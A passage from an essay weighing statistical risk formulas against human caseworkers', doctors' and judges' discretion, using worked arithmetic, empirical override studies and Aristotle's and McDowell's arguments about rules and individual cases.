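$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} L\big(p(v_i), y_i\big) = \sum_{v} \frac{n_v}{N}\Big[q_v\,L\big(p(v),1\big) + (1-q_v)\,L\big(p(v),0\big)\Big].$$

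4. Each prediction appears in only one bracket, so you get the lowest average by making each bracket as small as possible separately. The only fact about people in a bracket is the rate $q_v$.

The best prediction for a person therefore depends only on the penalty and on how often the outcome happens to people with the same record.

Irene and Colin belong to groups with a rate of 0.64. If the penalty is the squared error, $(p-y)^2$, the bracket equals $(p-q_v)^2 + q_v(1-q_v)$, which is smallest when $p = 0.64$. If the forecaster must answer yes or no and loses one point per mistake, the best answer is "yes" for the whole group, because "yes" is wrong for 36 people in a hundred and "no" is wrong for 64. If the forecaster loses four points for a missed admission and one for a false alarm, the best answer is "yes" for every group with a rate above 20 per cent.

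This is why Recht talks about metrical determinism. People can argue about which penalty to use and what to put in the record, but those two choices determine which predictions are best. After that, they only have to estimate the rates. On Recht's reading, statistics beat judgement in Meehl's work largely because Meehl set up a comparison that only statistics could win.

"Almost" is needed because the best predictions in the proof use rates that are known only afterwards. A real formula has to estimate them from past cases, and the rates change over time. Recht mentions medical risk scores that stay in use for decades although they lose their accuracy within years. A good doctor might predict better than one of those scores, so the empirical comparisons were worth doing.

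The proof also helps to explain why clinicians predict less accurately than formulas. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had rated personality test results as psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. Every equation predicted the true diagnoses better than the clinician whose ratings it was based on. Grove and Meehl put this down to clinicians applying their own weights inconsistently. If a clinician makes different predictions for two people with identical records, at least one of those predictions is usually not the best available.

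But that criticism applies only if there is no information beyond the record. The sister is left out of the calculation at step 1, before any averaging. If the council recorded departing carers, it would split Irene's group in two and use a separate rate for each, so averaging over groups can take account of a great deal of context.

Averaging makes some context look worthless. Suppose that 64 of 100 people with Irene's record go into hospital. Ten of the 100 have a carer about to leave, and nine of those ten are admitted, compared with 55 of the other 90. Anyone would want to know who those ten are, but knowing barely changes the average result. The best yes-or-no forecast is "yes" for both groups, so it is right 64 times in 100 with or without the information about carers. If the forecasts are probabilities scored by squared error, the average penalty falls only from 0.230 to 0.223. A statistician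 deciding which questions to keep on the form could easily drop the one about carers.

### Broken legs

It would be absurd to rely on a statistical table to predict whether Meehl's cinema-going professor will see a film once he has broken his leg. Meehl asked what happens when clinicians are free to depart from the table whenever they think they have found a similar exception.

Suppose 100 people have the same record and 80 of them will succeed in a training course. The formula predicts success for all 100 and is right about 80. A clinician reverses ten predictions because she has noticed something special about those people, and six of the ten do fail. She has corrected six mistakes and introduced four, so the number of correct predictions rises from 80 to 82.

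In general, if she reverses $k$ predictions and is right about a fraction $h$ of them, she gains $kh$ correct predictions and loses $k(1-h)$. The change is

$$kh - k(1-h) = k(2h-1),$$

which is positive only when $h$ is more than one half. That may sound like a low bar. But only 20 of the 100 people fail, so if she picked her ten at random she would be right about two of them on average, and the total would drop to 74. To break even she has to pick out failures two and a half times as well as chance.

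Grove and Meehl use this arithmetic against clinicians. Where the clinician and the formula agree, they are equally accurate. If clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate than it overall, but in the studies they aren't. So when they overrule the formula, they must be wrong at least as often as they are right.

Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in this argument. Clinicians often disagree with the formula because they weigh the same facts badly or inconsistently, without having noticed anything special. Suppose our clinician makes ten reversals for special reasons and is right about seven, which gains four correct predictions. She makes another 20 through inconsistency and is right about six, which loses eight. She ends up with 76 correct predictions, so she would score worse than the formula in a study. If her manager then told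 her to stop looking for broken legs, she would fall to 72. The better policy would be to start from the formula and keep only the ten special exceptions. Grove and Meehl suggest much the same, with a high threshold for making an exception, and say that they knew of no study that had looked into it.

### Asking for a track record

Meehl ends his book by saying that "always the actuary will have the final word". If a clinician says that a case is different, he would ask how often she has been right when she said so before. If nobody has kept count, someone should, and if she has done worse than the actuarial table, we should ignore her.

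This is a clever answer to Allport because it doesn't require cases to resemble each other. We can group the cases of Irene's sister and the professor's leg and count them together because an expert thought each fact overrode the usual rate, even though they have nothing else in common.

In practice, it is hard to tell from a count whether someone's exceptions are better than chance. Tossing a coin would give at least six right out of ten 38 per cent of the time, so the clinician's six good exceptions are weak evidence of skill. If her true hit rate is 60 per cent, she would need about 200 exceptions for a good chance of passing a conventional statistical test. At ten a year, that would take 20 years. Her employer could pool her exceptions with her colleagues', but the result would describe the group and might not apply to her.

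Some outcomes are also never observed. If the caseworker gives Irene the flat and Irene stays out of hospital, the flat may have helped, or Irene might have stayed out without it. The caseworker can't check her forecast as someone who only observes could, because acting on it may have changed the outcome that would have tested it.

Grove and Meehl accept some exceptions without any counting. The broken leg qualifies because anyone can check the cast and everybody knows that a man in a hip cast can't go out. Irene's case meets about half of this standard. The caseworker can ask to see the sister's plane ticket, but how badly Irene will cope on her own is a matter of opinion. A council that followed Meehl would probably want to see how the caseworker's similar hunches had turned out. I don't object to that caution, because Colin would lose his flat if the exception were wrong.

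Recht replies that the demand for a track record assumes what is in dispute. Counting hits already means judging by averages, and doctors and judges often care about benefits the metric leaves out. He also says that the people concerned care more about the effect on the individual than about the average effect. He is right that the metric has to be chosen before anyone can count hits, but he doesn't offer another way to compare two decision-makers, and he himself asks how else we could compare them than by the body of their work.

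In the revolver case, even a unique individual should want the best average, because it describes that person's own chances. The council's average combines results for different people. Suppose that a new scoring rule makes the right decision for 720 applicants in 1,000, where the old one managed 700. It corrects 50 mistakes and makes 30 new ones. An applicant who has no idea whether she'd be among the 50 or the 30 should welcome the change. But if the 30 are all people whose carers are about to leave, Irene knows she is one of them and that the new rule is worse for her. Citing the higher total doesn't address her objection, though whether she has a moral claim to be treated as an individual is a separate question.

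### Accurate forecasts and good decisions

The economist Charles Manski objects to the contest for a different reason. Even if formulas do forecast more accurately, it doesn't follow that people should obey them. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, apply this to guidelines for preventing breast cancer. One US guideline recommends routine checks for a woman whose chance of invasive cancer in the next five years is below 1.7 per cent, and something more aggressive if it is higher. The best threshold depends on what is at stake:

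$$p^* = \frac{\text{harm of aggressive care if no cancer develops}}{\text{that harm} + \text{benefit of aggressive care if cancer develops}}$$

A threshold of 1.7 per cent therefore makes sense if the benefit is about 58 times the harm.

The decision depends only on which side of the line a woman's risk falls. If her true risk is 3 per cent and her doctor guesses 10, the doctor has made a large error but still chooses the right care. If her true risk is 1.8 per cent and a model estimates 1.6, the estimate is almost exactly right but leads to the wrong choice, though the mistake does little harm so near the line. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, criticises mean squared error, a standard measure of accuracy in medical research, for this reason. A large error doesn't show that decisions will be bad, although a small one suggests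 they will be good.

Most of the psychological studies tested yes-or-no predictions rather than probabilities. These predictions normally show only whether the forecaster thought the chance was above or below one half. If 1,000 women each have a 1.7 per cent risk of cancer, predicting "no cancer" for all of them would be right about 983 times but wouldn't help in choosing their care.

The broken-leg example also changes when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that overlooking someone who will fail earns three penalty points and wrongly predicting failure earns one. The formula's best option is still to predict success for all 100 people, and its 20 oversights earn 60 points. Suppose the clinician then reverses ten predictions and is right about only three. The number of correct predictions falls from 80 to 76, so by Meehl's count she should not have overruled the formula. But her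 17 oversights earn 51 points and her seven false alarms earn seven, for a total of 58. With these penalties, making exceptions helps whenever more than a quarter of them are right. The same problem arises when doctors are compared with diagnostic rules. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between them mainly to where each sets the threshold for calling a test positive, and says that the better choice depends on the harms and benefits.

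The risk calculator behind the breast cancer guideline uses the number of close relatives who have had the disease but not how old they were when they got it, which a doctor can ask about. According to Manski and Sheshinski, a doctor who used such facts perfectly could only do better than the guideline. The gain would be the share of patients whose best treatment changes, multiplied by how much better off each would be. But real doctors make mistakes with the extra facts, and these can outweigh the gain. Which effect is larger varies from one setting to another, and we can't tell from seventy years of accuracy studies, so none of this proves that doctors should ignore guidelines.

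Manski's own standard is patients' expected welfare, which is still an average. His argument therefore counts against averaging accuracy, but not against averaging in general.

### Objectives that aren't plain averages

An institution can optimise something other than the average result. Manski discusses two criteria that guard against bad surprises. Suppose an established drug cures 50 patients in 100, and a new one cures either 40 or 70, but nobody yet knows which. Under *maximin*, the institution chooses the drug with the better worst case, which is the established one, since 50 is better than 40. Under *minimax regret*, it chooses the drug that limits how much it could lose by choosing wrongly. It could lose 10 cures with the new drug and 20 with the established one, so it chooses the new drug. Both criteria guard against uncertainty about how well the drugs work, but they still compare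 total cures, so neither gives special protection to the patient who does worst.

To protect her, the objective has to treat people differently according to how badly off they are. Suppose a flat would raise Nadia's wellbeing from 20 to 30 on some scale, and Tom's from 60 to 75. A *priority-weighted* objective gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, for instance by adding up the square roots of people's wellbeing. A *worst-case* objective counts only the wellbeing of whoever ends up worst off.

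| Objective | Nadia gets the flat | Tom gets the flat | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 90 | 95 | Tom |
| Sum of square roots | 13.22 | 13.13 | Nadia |
| Lowest wellbeing | 30 | 20 | Nadia |

So premise 4 isn't true of optimisation in general. The council could include its concern for the worst off in the objective it maximises. The drawback of the worst-case version is that it would help someone from 20 to 21 before helping someone else from 25 to 80. Priority weights avoid this if they aren't too steep, but someone has to decide how steep to make them.

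Using these objectives isn't enough on its own to avoid Recht's result. If the council multiplies each penalty by a weight that depends on the person's record and outcome, the numbers in every bracket of his sum change, but the best prediction still depends only on the group's rate, the weights and the penalty. Minimising the penalty of the worst-off group changes even less. The predictions that make every bracket as small as possible also make the largest bracket as small as possible, so they remain optimal. Scarcity makes a difference because one flat can't go to two groups, so the choice of objective determines who gets it, as it did with Nadia and Tom.

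Protecting the worst-off *individual* does stop predictions from depending on group rates, but the result is useless because nearly everyone gets a prediction of 0.5. Under squared error, if some people in a group are admitted and others aren't, a prediction of 0.64 gives each person who isn't admitted a penalty of 0.41. Only a prediction of 0.5 minimises the largest penalty in the group, whether the group's admission rate is 2 per cent or 98 per cent.

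Changing the objective would help Irene only if the council could tell that she was badly off. Because her sister visits every morning, she looks on record like someone who is coping, so a rule that gave absolute priority to the worst off could well put her further down the list than judging by the average did.

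## What human decision-makers know that the record does not

Premise 5 is that what an optimising procedure leaves out bears on how the institution should treat a person. This is partly a factual claim. If caseworkers who know facts like those about Irene's sister can neither forecast better than the form nor choose better help, the council loses little by ignoring what they know, at least in terms of results. Seventy years of comparisons between clinicians and formulas don't settle the matter, because a person can do worse than a formula and still know something useful.

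*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which an outcome depends on two factors, only one of which is on record. A formula uses the exact value of the recorded factor but has no information about the other. An expert notices both, but only as "high" or "low", and a bit erratically. The formula may well be more accurate overall, but the expert's opinion contains information that no formula could extract from the record.

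### Swapping decisions between matching patients

Alur and colleagues devised a test that can detect such information. Let $X$ be a person's record, $\hat{Y}$ the expert's decision and $Y$ the outcome. The test starts by assuming that the expert knows nothing useful beyond the record, which statisticians write as

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X.$$

This means that among people with the same record, the expert's decision tells you nothing about the outcome. If so, you could swap the expert's decisions about two such people, and on average the decisions would fit the outcomes as well as before. The test checks whether that is true:

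1. Find pairs of people whose records are identical, or nearly so.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and swap the two decisions if it lands heads.
3. Count how many decisions in the shuffled data are wrong.
4. Repeat this many times, and work out the share of shuffled datasets with fewer errors than the real one, settling ties at random.

If that share is tiny, luck is a poor explanation for how well the real decisions fitted the outcomes.

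The researchers tried this on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard risk score for such patients uses nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse, but a doctor can ask the patient about them.

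Judged on accuracy alone, the doctors did badly. They admitted 86 per cent of patients, although only about 42 per cent of all patients needed admission, and their decisions were correct about 55 per cent of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60 per cent of the time, but it would have missed about 2 per cent of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 1 per cent.

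The test result was very different. Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts. Swapping the decisions within a pair changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted just one of the two patients and just one needed admission. There were 44 such pairs, and in 42 of them the doctors had admitted the right patient.

So no model that uses only those nine facts could capture everything the doctors knew. But the simple rule was still more accurate than the doctors, so this doesn't show that they should make the decision alone. Their knowledge may also have been possible to record. If blood thinners explained the result, the hospital could add a box for them, and the doctors might then fail the test.

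A negative result is harder to interpret. The expert may have no useful extra knowledge, or there may be too few informative pairs to reveal it. A doctor who admitted every patient could never pass, whatever she knew, because none of her pairs would be informative. With only 100 pairs from the same hospitals, the doctors were right in five informative pairs and wrong in one, which isn't enough to pass by the usual standard.

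The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. That is only roughly true here, because urgent treatment in hospital was one of the outcomes that counted as showing a patient needed admission. The researchers think the problem is small, since a different specialist usually decided on that treatment, and patients whom the doctors wrongly sent home would often have come back.

Exact matches are rare when the record is something like an X-ray. In Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, the solution is to sort cases into groups that "look the same" to a whole class of models, meaning that no model in the class can predict much about who within a group has the condition. Suppose that 100 patients form such a group and 60 of them have a collapsed lung. A model can do little better than give each of them a 60 per cent chance, for an average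 squared error of 0.24. A doctor says "yes" to 50 of them, of whom 40 have the condition, and "no" to the other 50, of whom 20 have it. Giving the first 50 an 80 per cent chance and the rest a 40 per cent chance reduces the error to 0.20. In general, using the expert's opinion in this way reduces the error by at least

$$4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, \hat{Y})^2,$$

minus a small allowance for whatever the models can still predict within the group. (The covariance here is $0.40 - 0.60 \times 0.50 = 0.10$, which gives the reduction of 0.04.)

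In a real X-ray task, doctors were no more accurate than the models overall, but their judgement improved the predictions for a subset of nearly 30 per cent of patients. The doctors may have known something that wasn't in the image, or seen something in it that those models missed. A better model could detect what those models missed, but it would still lack any information that wasn't in the image.

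### Advisers at Georgia State

But Irene's caseworker is choosing whom to help as well as forecasting. The closest study of this kind of knowledge is about university advisers, whose job is to work out what a struggling student needs.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, analysed data from a randomised trial at Georgia State University of 1,037 students who started in 2016. The university gave 517 of them ordinary advising. The other 520 got specially trained advisers, regular reviews of their degree plans, and software that flagged students at risk. After four years the second group had grades 0.16 points higher on average and six more credits, and after six years their graduation rate was 7 per cent higher. None of the ten other institutions in the trial had significant positive results.

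The trial shows that the whole package worked at Georgia State, but not how much of the effect came from the advisers' judgement, because the university didn't randomise that separately. Schechtman and colleagues looked for evidence about judgement in the advisers' logs, which covered 5,269 meetings. For each meeting, the adviser ticked which of 20 interventions they had used, such as telling the student to correct a timetable or see an instructor. The advisers also left 1,888 free-form comments.

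The researchers adapted the swapping test by replacing the expert's prediction with the adviser's action. For pairs of students with similar records, they tested whether receiving a particular intervention was related to the student's grades that term or enrolment for the next. After removing students with missing data, they had 424 students and 3,507 meetings.

Five of the 20 interventions passed. Students whose advisers worked with them on a degree planner were more likely to get high grades, and students to whom advisers recommended a schedule were more likely to return the next term. The other three were associated with lower grades: asking the student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule, and warning about problems with progress towards a degree. Advisers probably used these three with students who they could tell were in trouble, so the lower grades don't necessarily mean that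 the advice did harm.

The five interventions that passed made up 5,615 of the 8,385 that advisers logged, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two in three were plausibly "expertly targeted" using context that an algorithm didn't have. This count is generous because it includes every use of those five, and advisers recommended a schedule to most students by default.

A bigger problem is that the researchers matched students on facts from when they enrolled, such as high school grades and family finances, and left out grades and credits from later terms. An adviser who called in a student because she had failed two courses last term could therefore appear to be using context outside the record, although the university had those results in its own database.

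The researchers also prove that data of this kind alone cannot establish expert targeting. They call an action expertly targeted if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm couldn't see, and that same thing is why it helps. Their proof constructs two causal models that produce identical data, though only one includes expert targeting. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 students have the same record and an adviser recommends a schedule to 100 of them.

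| | Return with a recommendation | Return without one |
|---|---|---|
| *Adviser A:* the 100 who got one | 90 | 60 |
| *Adviser A:* the other 100 | 70 | 70 |
| *Adviser B:* the 100 who got one | 90 | 90 |
| *Adviser B:* the other 100 | 70 | 70 |

Adviser A found 100 students with awkward jobs and fitted their classes around their shifts, which kept 30 of them at university. Adviser B's 100 students asked about next term's classes because they already meant to come back. In both cases, the university sees 90 students return from one group of 100 and 70 from the other, because it never observes what the same students would have done without advice. Passing the test is therefore necessary for expert targeting (unless two effects happen to cancel exactly) but not sufficient.

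The comments matter because they describe students' circumstances. One student had a health condition and needed classrooms close together. Another had no permanent home. Two students wanted to put off maths. The adviser let one withdraw because she was struggling and had a realistic plan to take the course in the summer, but pressed the other to enrol because he only wanted a break and needed the credits. These circumstances, which critics call context, led the adviser to treat similar requests differently.

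Other comments are less impressive. The most common reason for asking a student to make an appointment, given in 109 of the 166 cases the researchers counted, was that the student hadn't made one or had missed one, which software could easily log. Some comments also describe students who, like Adviser B's, came in asking for a schedule. The study makes it very plausible that good advisers use facts that no form would ask for, but it can't show how often those facts made a difference.

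### Judges who override a risk score

People who depart from a score often do much worse than this. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States, who see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and may overrule the recommendation. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained.

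A judge might overrule the algorithm only because she is more lenient, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked how many of her 83 failed to appear in court or were arrested again, and how many of the 83 with the lowest scores would have done so.

But judges had detained some of those 83, so nobody can see what they would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the fact that the city assigned cases to judges almost at random. The most lenient judges released almost everyone with a low score, so their cases show how such people behave when free. For higher scores, the researchers had to extrapolate from the pattern across judges, and several other methods of extrapolation gave similar answers.

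In a study published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, Angelova and colleagues examined 62 judges and 37,855 cases. On average, overriding the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct by defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random.

The law in this city requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, though they may have had other aims, such as sparing a defendant who has children to look after. The researchers also found much the same result when they counted only violent crime, weighted offences by their cost to society, or looked separately at defendants of different races and ages.

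The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, and this was not just luck. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after an adjustment for noise. So a few judges have the kind of track record that Meehl wanted from anyone who claimed to have spotted a broken leg.

The better judges overrule the algorithm at least as often as their colleagues do, and they treat the facts that go into the score in almost the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two models performed almost equally well. The better judges outperformed the model of themselves, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. What the better judges add must therefore come mostly from information outside the score. Their result differs from Lewis Goldberg's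 earlier finding that most clinicians did worse than equations fitted to their own ratings.

In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the worse judges also became less likely to release other defendants after hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points.

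Even the better judges may be a slightly awkward example for critics of optimisation, because their extra information was mostly on paper already, in parts of a written report that the score did not use. Bail judges in this city usually decide from that report before the hearing, which takes less than five minutes. The better judges are therefore evidence that a score can leave out facts that matter, but not that a judge has to meet a defendant to learn them.

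### Doctors and hiring managers

The bail study fits some earlier work on overrides. As Angelova and colleagues recount, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found in 2018 that hiring managers who often overruled a job test made worse hires. A 2021 study by Jason Abaluck and co-authors found that many doctors who departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat did no better than if they had chosen at random.

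Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* that averages of this kind can be unfair to individuals. Suppose a cautious doctor catches 90 per cent of risky pregnancies but raises false alarms for 60 per cent of safe ones, while a relaxed doctor catches 40 per cent with 10 per cent false alarms. An algorithm might match either doctor exactly, depending on its threshold. On average, the two doctors catch 65 per cent with 35 per cent false alarms, but the algorithm might catch 75 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. The average therefore makes the doctors look worse than the algorithm, although neither of them is.

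Feng and colleagues therefore compared an algorithm with individual doctors, using data from a free Chinese health check for couples planning a pregnancy. They counted the algorithm as better than a doctor only if it could catch more risky pregnancies without raising more false alarms, or raise fewer false alarms without catching fewer risky pregnancies. The doctor's record also had to be long enough to make the result fairly certain. The algorithm was better than 46.1 per cent of the doctors. When the researchers replaced only those doctors' diagnoses with the algorithm's and tested the result on separate data, the share of risky pregnancies caught rose by 46.6 per cent and the rate of false alarms fell by 10.1 per cent.

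The algorithm was only moderately accurate, so the size of the gain shows how poor some of the doctors' diagnoses were. Some doctors called almost every patient high-risk, and others almost none. The algorithm replaced 51.2 per cent of doctors who had worked only in township clinics and 39.8 per cent of those who had worked only in county hospitals. We can't conclude that the remaining doctors were better than the algorithm, because the typical doctor had only about 400 cases to be judged on, and some may have been kept for lack of evidence.

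### Child protection workers

In US child protection, staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Much of the early research concerned the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, and the findings at first seemed to favour staff discretion. A technical fault had made the tool show some wrong scores, and Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the tool in those cases. A related paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found no evidence that staff followed the tool more readily for one racial group than another in a way that would worsen existing injustices.

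A 2022 study then reported that staff had reduced the tool's racial disparities. After the county sent them corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. Decisions by the tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent respectively, a gap of 7.1 points.

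A smaller gap doesn't by itself show that staff knew something useful, because tossing a coin for every family would have eliminated it. Evidence that they chose the right families is weaker. The tool was 4.5 points more accurate than staff in the original data, but staff were 2 points more accurate in the corrected data, so Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also argue that accuracy is a poor test because staff were not trying to predict what the tool predicts.

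Staff may largely have carried on as before, since the gap in the same figures was 7.8 points before the tool arrived. More recently, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that giving staff the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in who was investigated and who was taken from home. So some of the credit may belong to the tool.

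Two randomised trials have since measured outcomes for the children. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) covered 4,681 reports in one county. Teams of about five people had a few minutes to discuss each report. For a random set of families, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 estimating the chance that the child would be in foster care within two years. Hospital admissions for injury were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

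Surprisingly, the teams with the score didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest they spent more of the discussion on matters the score left out, such as who lived in the household and what had changed recently. The score summarised the family's history, which someone would otherwise have had to piece together. The benefits were greatest for complicated reports, including those where staff said they were unsure.

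Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This is less certain than the fall in injuries, because they had to calculate what the algorithm would have achieved. Letting it make the decisions was not legally or practically possible.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports the other trial, which followed 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The staff seem to have helped children by bringing their decisions closer to the score. Both trials are good evidence that scores can improve human decisions, but neither directly compares people who have a score with the score alone.

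### Why extra knowledge helps some people and not others

Some of the difference comes from what people can find out. Georgia State's advisers talked to the same students for years, and emergency doctors can question and examine a patient, whereas the bail judges mostly read a report. But access to the person isn't enough, since the Chinese doctors also saw their patients.

Those doctors typically diagnosed new patients without knowing how earlier patients' pregnancies had turned out, so a doctor who flagged nearly everybody had little chance to notice and correct the mistake. Bail judges get some feedback, since they hear when someone they released is arrested, but they don't find out which of the people they detained would have stayed out of trouble. This may be why years of experience made no detectable difference to how well they did.

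Advisers' time matters as well. Georgia State had cut its caseload from 700 students per adviser to 300, and advisers in the trial had about 150. Several of the other institutions couldn't keep enough advisers for that ratio, which may be one reason they didn't get the same results. A university that bought the software to save on staff probably wouldn't get them either.

Discretion also lets in prejudice. In Kentucky, Albright found that recommendations of leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges didn't follow the recommendations equally for both groups. A judge who knows a defendant's race has information that the score lacks, and both the defendant and the public may be better off if she doesn't use it.

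The nature of the task probably matters most. The bail judges had to forecast one thing, misconduct, and forecasting from a fixed list of facts is what formulas do best. An adviser has to choose among many kinds of help, and a risk score doesn't show which kind would work. The child protection score has the same limitation. It estimates which children are in danger, but staff also have to consider whether an investigation would make them safer. Grimon and Mills suggest that this is why the teams didn't simply follow the score. Even among the judges, the better ones were more likely to release people on condition that they got drug treatment or counselling.

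Irene's caseworker has met her and is choosing whom to help, so she is in a better position than a bail judge. But she could still be wrong about the sister, and she may never have learned whether her earlier hunches were right. The council could learn something about such hunches with little extra work by having caseworkers record, before each letting, whether they expect each applicant to be admitted to hospital if they don't get the flat. It could then pair applicants who had the same form and didn't get a flat, and check whose forecasts came true. This swapping test would be fair as long as the score alone decided who got the flats, because the forecasts then couldn't affect the outcome. It would take a few years of lettings, and it would measure only how well caseworkers predict admissions, not how well they can tell whom a flat would help.

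## General rules and the claim to be treated as an individual

Suppose the council gets more flats to people who would fare badly without one when it uses the score than when its caseworkers decide. Irene could still object that the council decided about her without considering her situation. If her objection is sound, leaving out context can wrong someone even when it improves results, and premise 5 doesn't depend on studies of accuracy. If it isn't, the case for context depends entirely on results, and could fail if a better model were available.

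### When a good law fits a case badly

Aristotle discusses a similar complaint about law in *Nicomachean Ethics*. A law has to use universal terms, but human affairs are too varied for a universal statement to be right about all of them. When the wording fits a case badly, Aristotle thinks the judge should decide as the legislator would have done if he had known about the case. He calls this correction *equity*. He attributes the bad fit to the nature of practical affairs, not to a fault in the law or the legislator.

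Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, part of *The Complete Aristotle*, gives the example of a law about wounding. Weapons come in so many kinds and sizes that a lifetime would be too short to list them, so legislators have to write rules for the usual case as if they held in every case. If the law sets a heavy penalty for striking someone with iron, its wording covers a man who slaps his neighbour while holding a door key, but a judge can reasonably say the legislators didn't have him in mind. In *Nicomachean Ethics V.10*, he compares this flexibility to the lead ruler that builders used for a moulding from Lesbos, because the ruler bent to the shape of the stone.

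Irene's caseworker could argue the same way. The council wrote its letting rule to house whoever would fare worst, and if the councillors had known about the sister's departure, they would presumably have wanted it to count. But equity wouldn't justify giving Irene the flat because the caseworker likes her or disagrees with the council about who deserves housing.

But this also makes equity a way of carrying out the council's purpose more accurately. If the score already did that better than caseworkers who were free to make exceptions, Irene would have little to complain about on Aristotle's argument.

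### Judgement without a rulebook

Aristotle's judge starts from a law that works most of the time, but the philosopher John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no set of universal principles captures what a person with a mature moral outlook knows, a thesis called *uncodifiability*. On his view, however carefully you write the principles down, you will meet cases where applying them mechanically seems wrong, even if you haven't changed your mind.

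One of McDowell's examples is a person who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She cares about both friendship and enjoying herself, and the evening gives her a reason to act on each. She acts well because she sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters, which McDowell calls perceiving its *salience*. A rule that friends in trouble come before parties could not replace this perception, because it would give the wrong answer if the friend had only mislaid an umbrella and the party was for her mother's ninetieth birthday. McDowell thinks nobody can rank their concerns in advance for every situation they might face.

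McDowell also denies that a good person always decides by weighing reasons. Suppose Colin would pay his rent more reliably than Irene. A weighted score might let this offset some of Irene's greater need. McDowell's good caseworker would give it no weight, because in this situation she wouldn't see it as a reason at all. A formula can imitate her by setting the weight to zero in such situations, but only if its designers can specify them or a model can learn to recognise them.

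People resist the idea that moral judgement can't be codified because they assume that someone who judges consistently must be following a rule, even if she can't state it. McDowell replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A man adds 2 each time until he reaches 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008. His answers up to 1000 fitted both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that", so they did not guarantee what he would do next. We trust people to go on as we would because we share a sense of what is similar to what, and McDowell thinks that even arithmetic depends on this. If so, moral judgement is not defective because it depends on it too.

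This removes an objection to the uncodifiability thesis but does not show that the thesis is true. McDowell supports it mostly by appealing to experience, saying that codification should seem implausible "to an unprejudiced eye".

W. D. Ross believed that general principles tell us which facts count as reasons, such as having made a promise, but that no exceptionless principle tells us what to do when those reasons conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, particularists such as Jonathan Dancy doubt even the principles about which facts count. In one of Dancy's examples, a boy squashes worms for fun. His pleasure would normally be a reason in favour of the act, but here it is a reason against it. On this view, adding more principles does not solve the problem, whether the list has seven or, as Berker puts it in *Particular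 Reasons*, "even 207".

### A pending charge that helps the defendant

Bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, provide a real example of a fact whose effect changes direction. Magistrates there either release people on a personal bond or set an amount they must pay first. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 of these decisions by 21 magistrates.

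When a man arrested for trespassing already has a felony charge pending, the charge seems to count against releasing him, because it suggests that he may be arrested again. But magistrates sometimes treated such a charge as a safeguard and released people in his position, reasoning that the felony case would ensure punishment if they offended again. If prosecutors are about to drop the felony case, that safeguard disappears and the charge counts against him again. If they are dropping it because they charged the wrong man, though, it shouldn't count against him either.

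A trained model can learn reversals like this, just as it could learn that a departing carer changes what an admission means. Manchanda and colleagues fitted decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions) to each magistrate's rulings. Some trees reproduced a magistrate's habit of releasing people when immigration authorities had asked for them to be held, apparently because the magistrate expected those authorities to deal with them.

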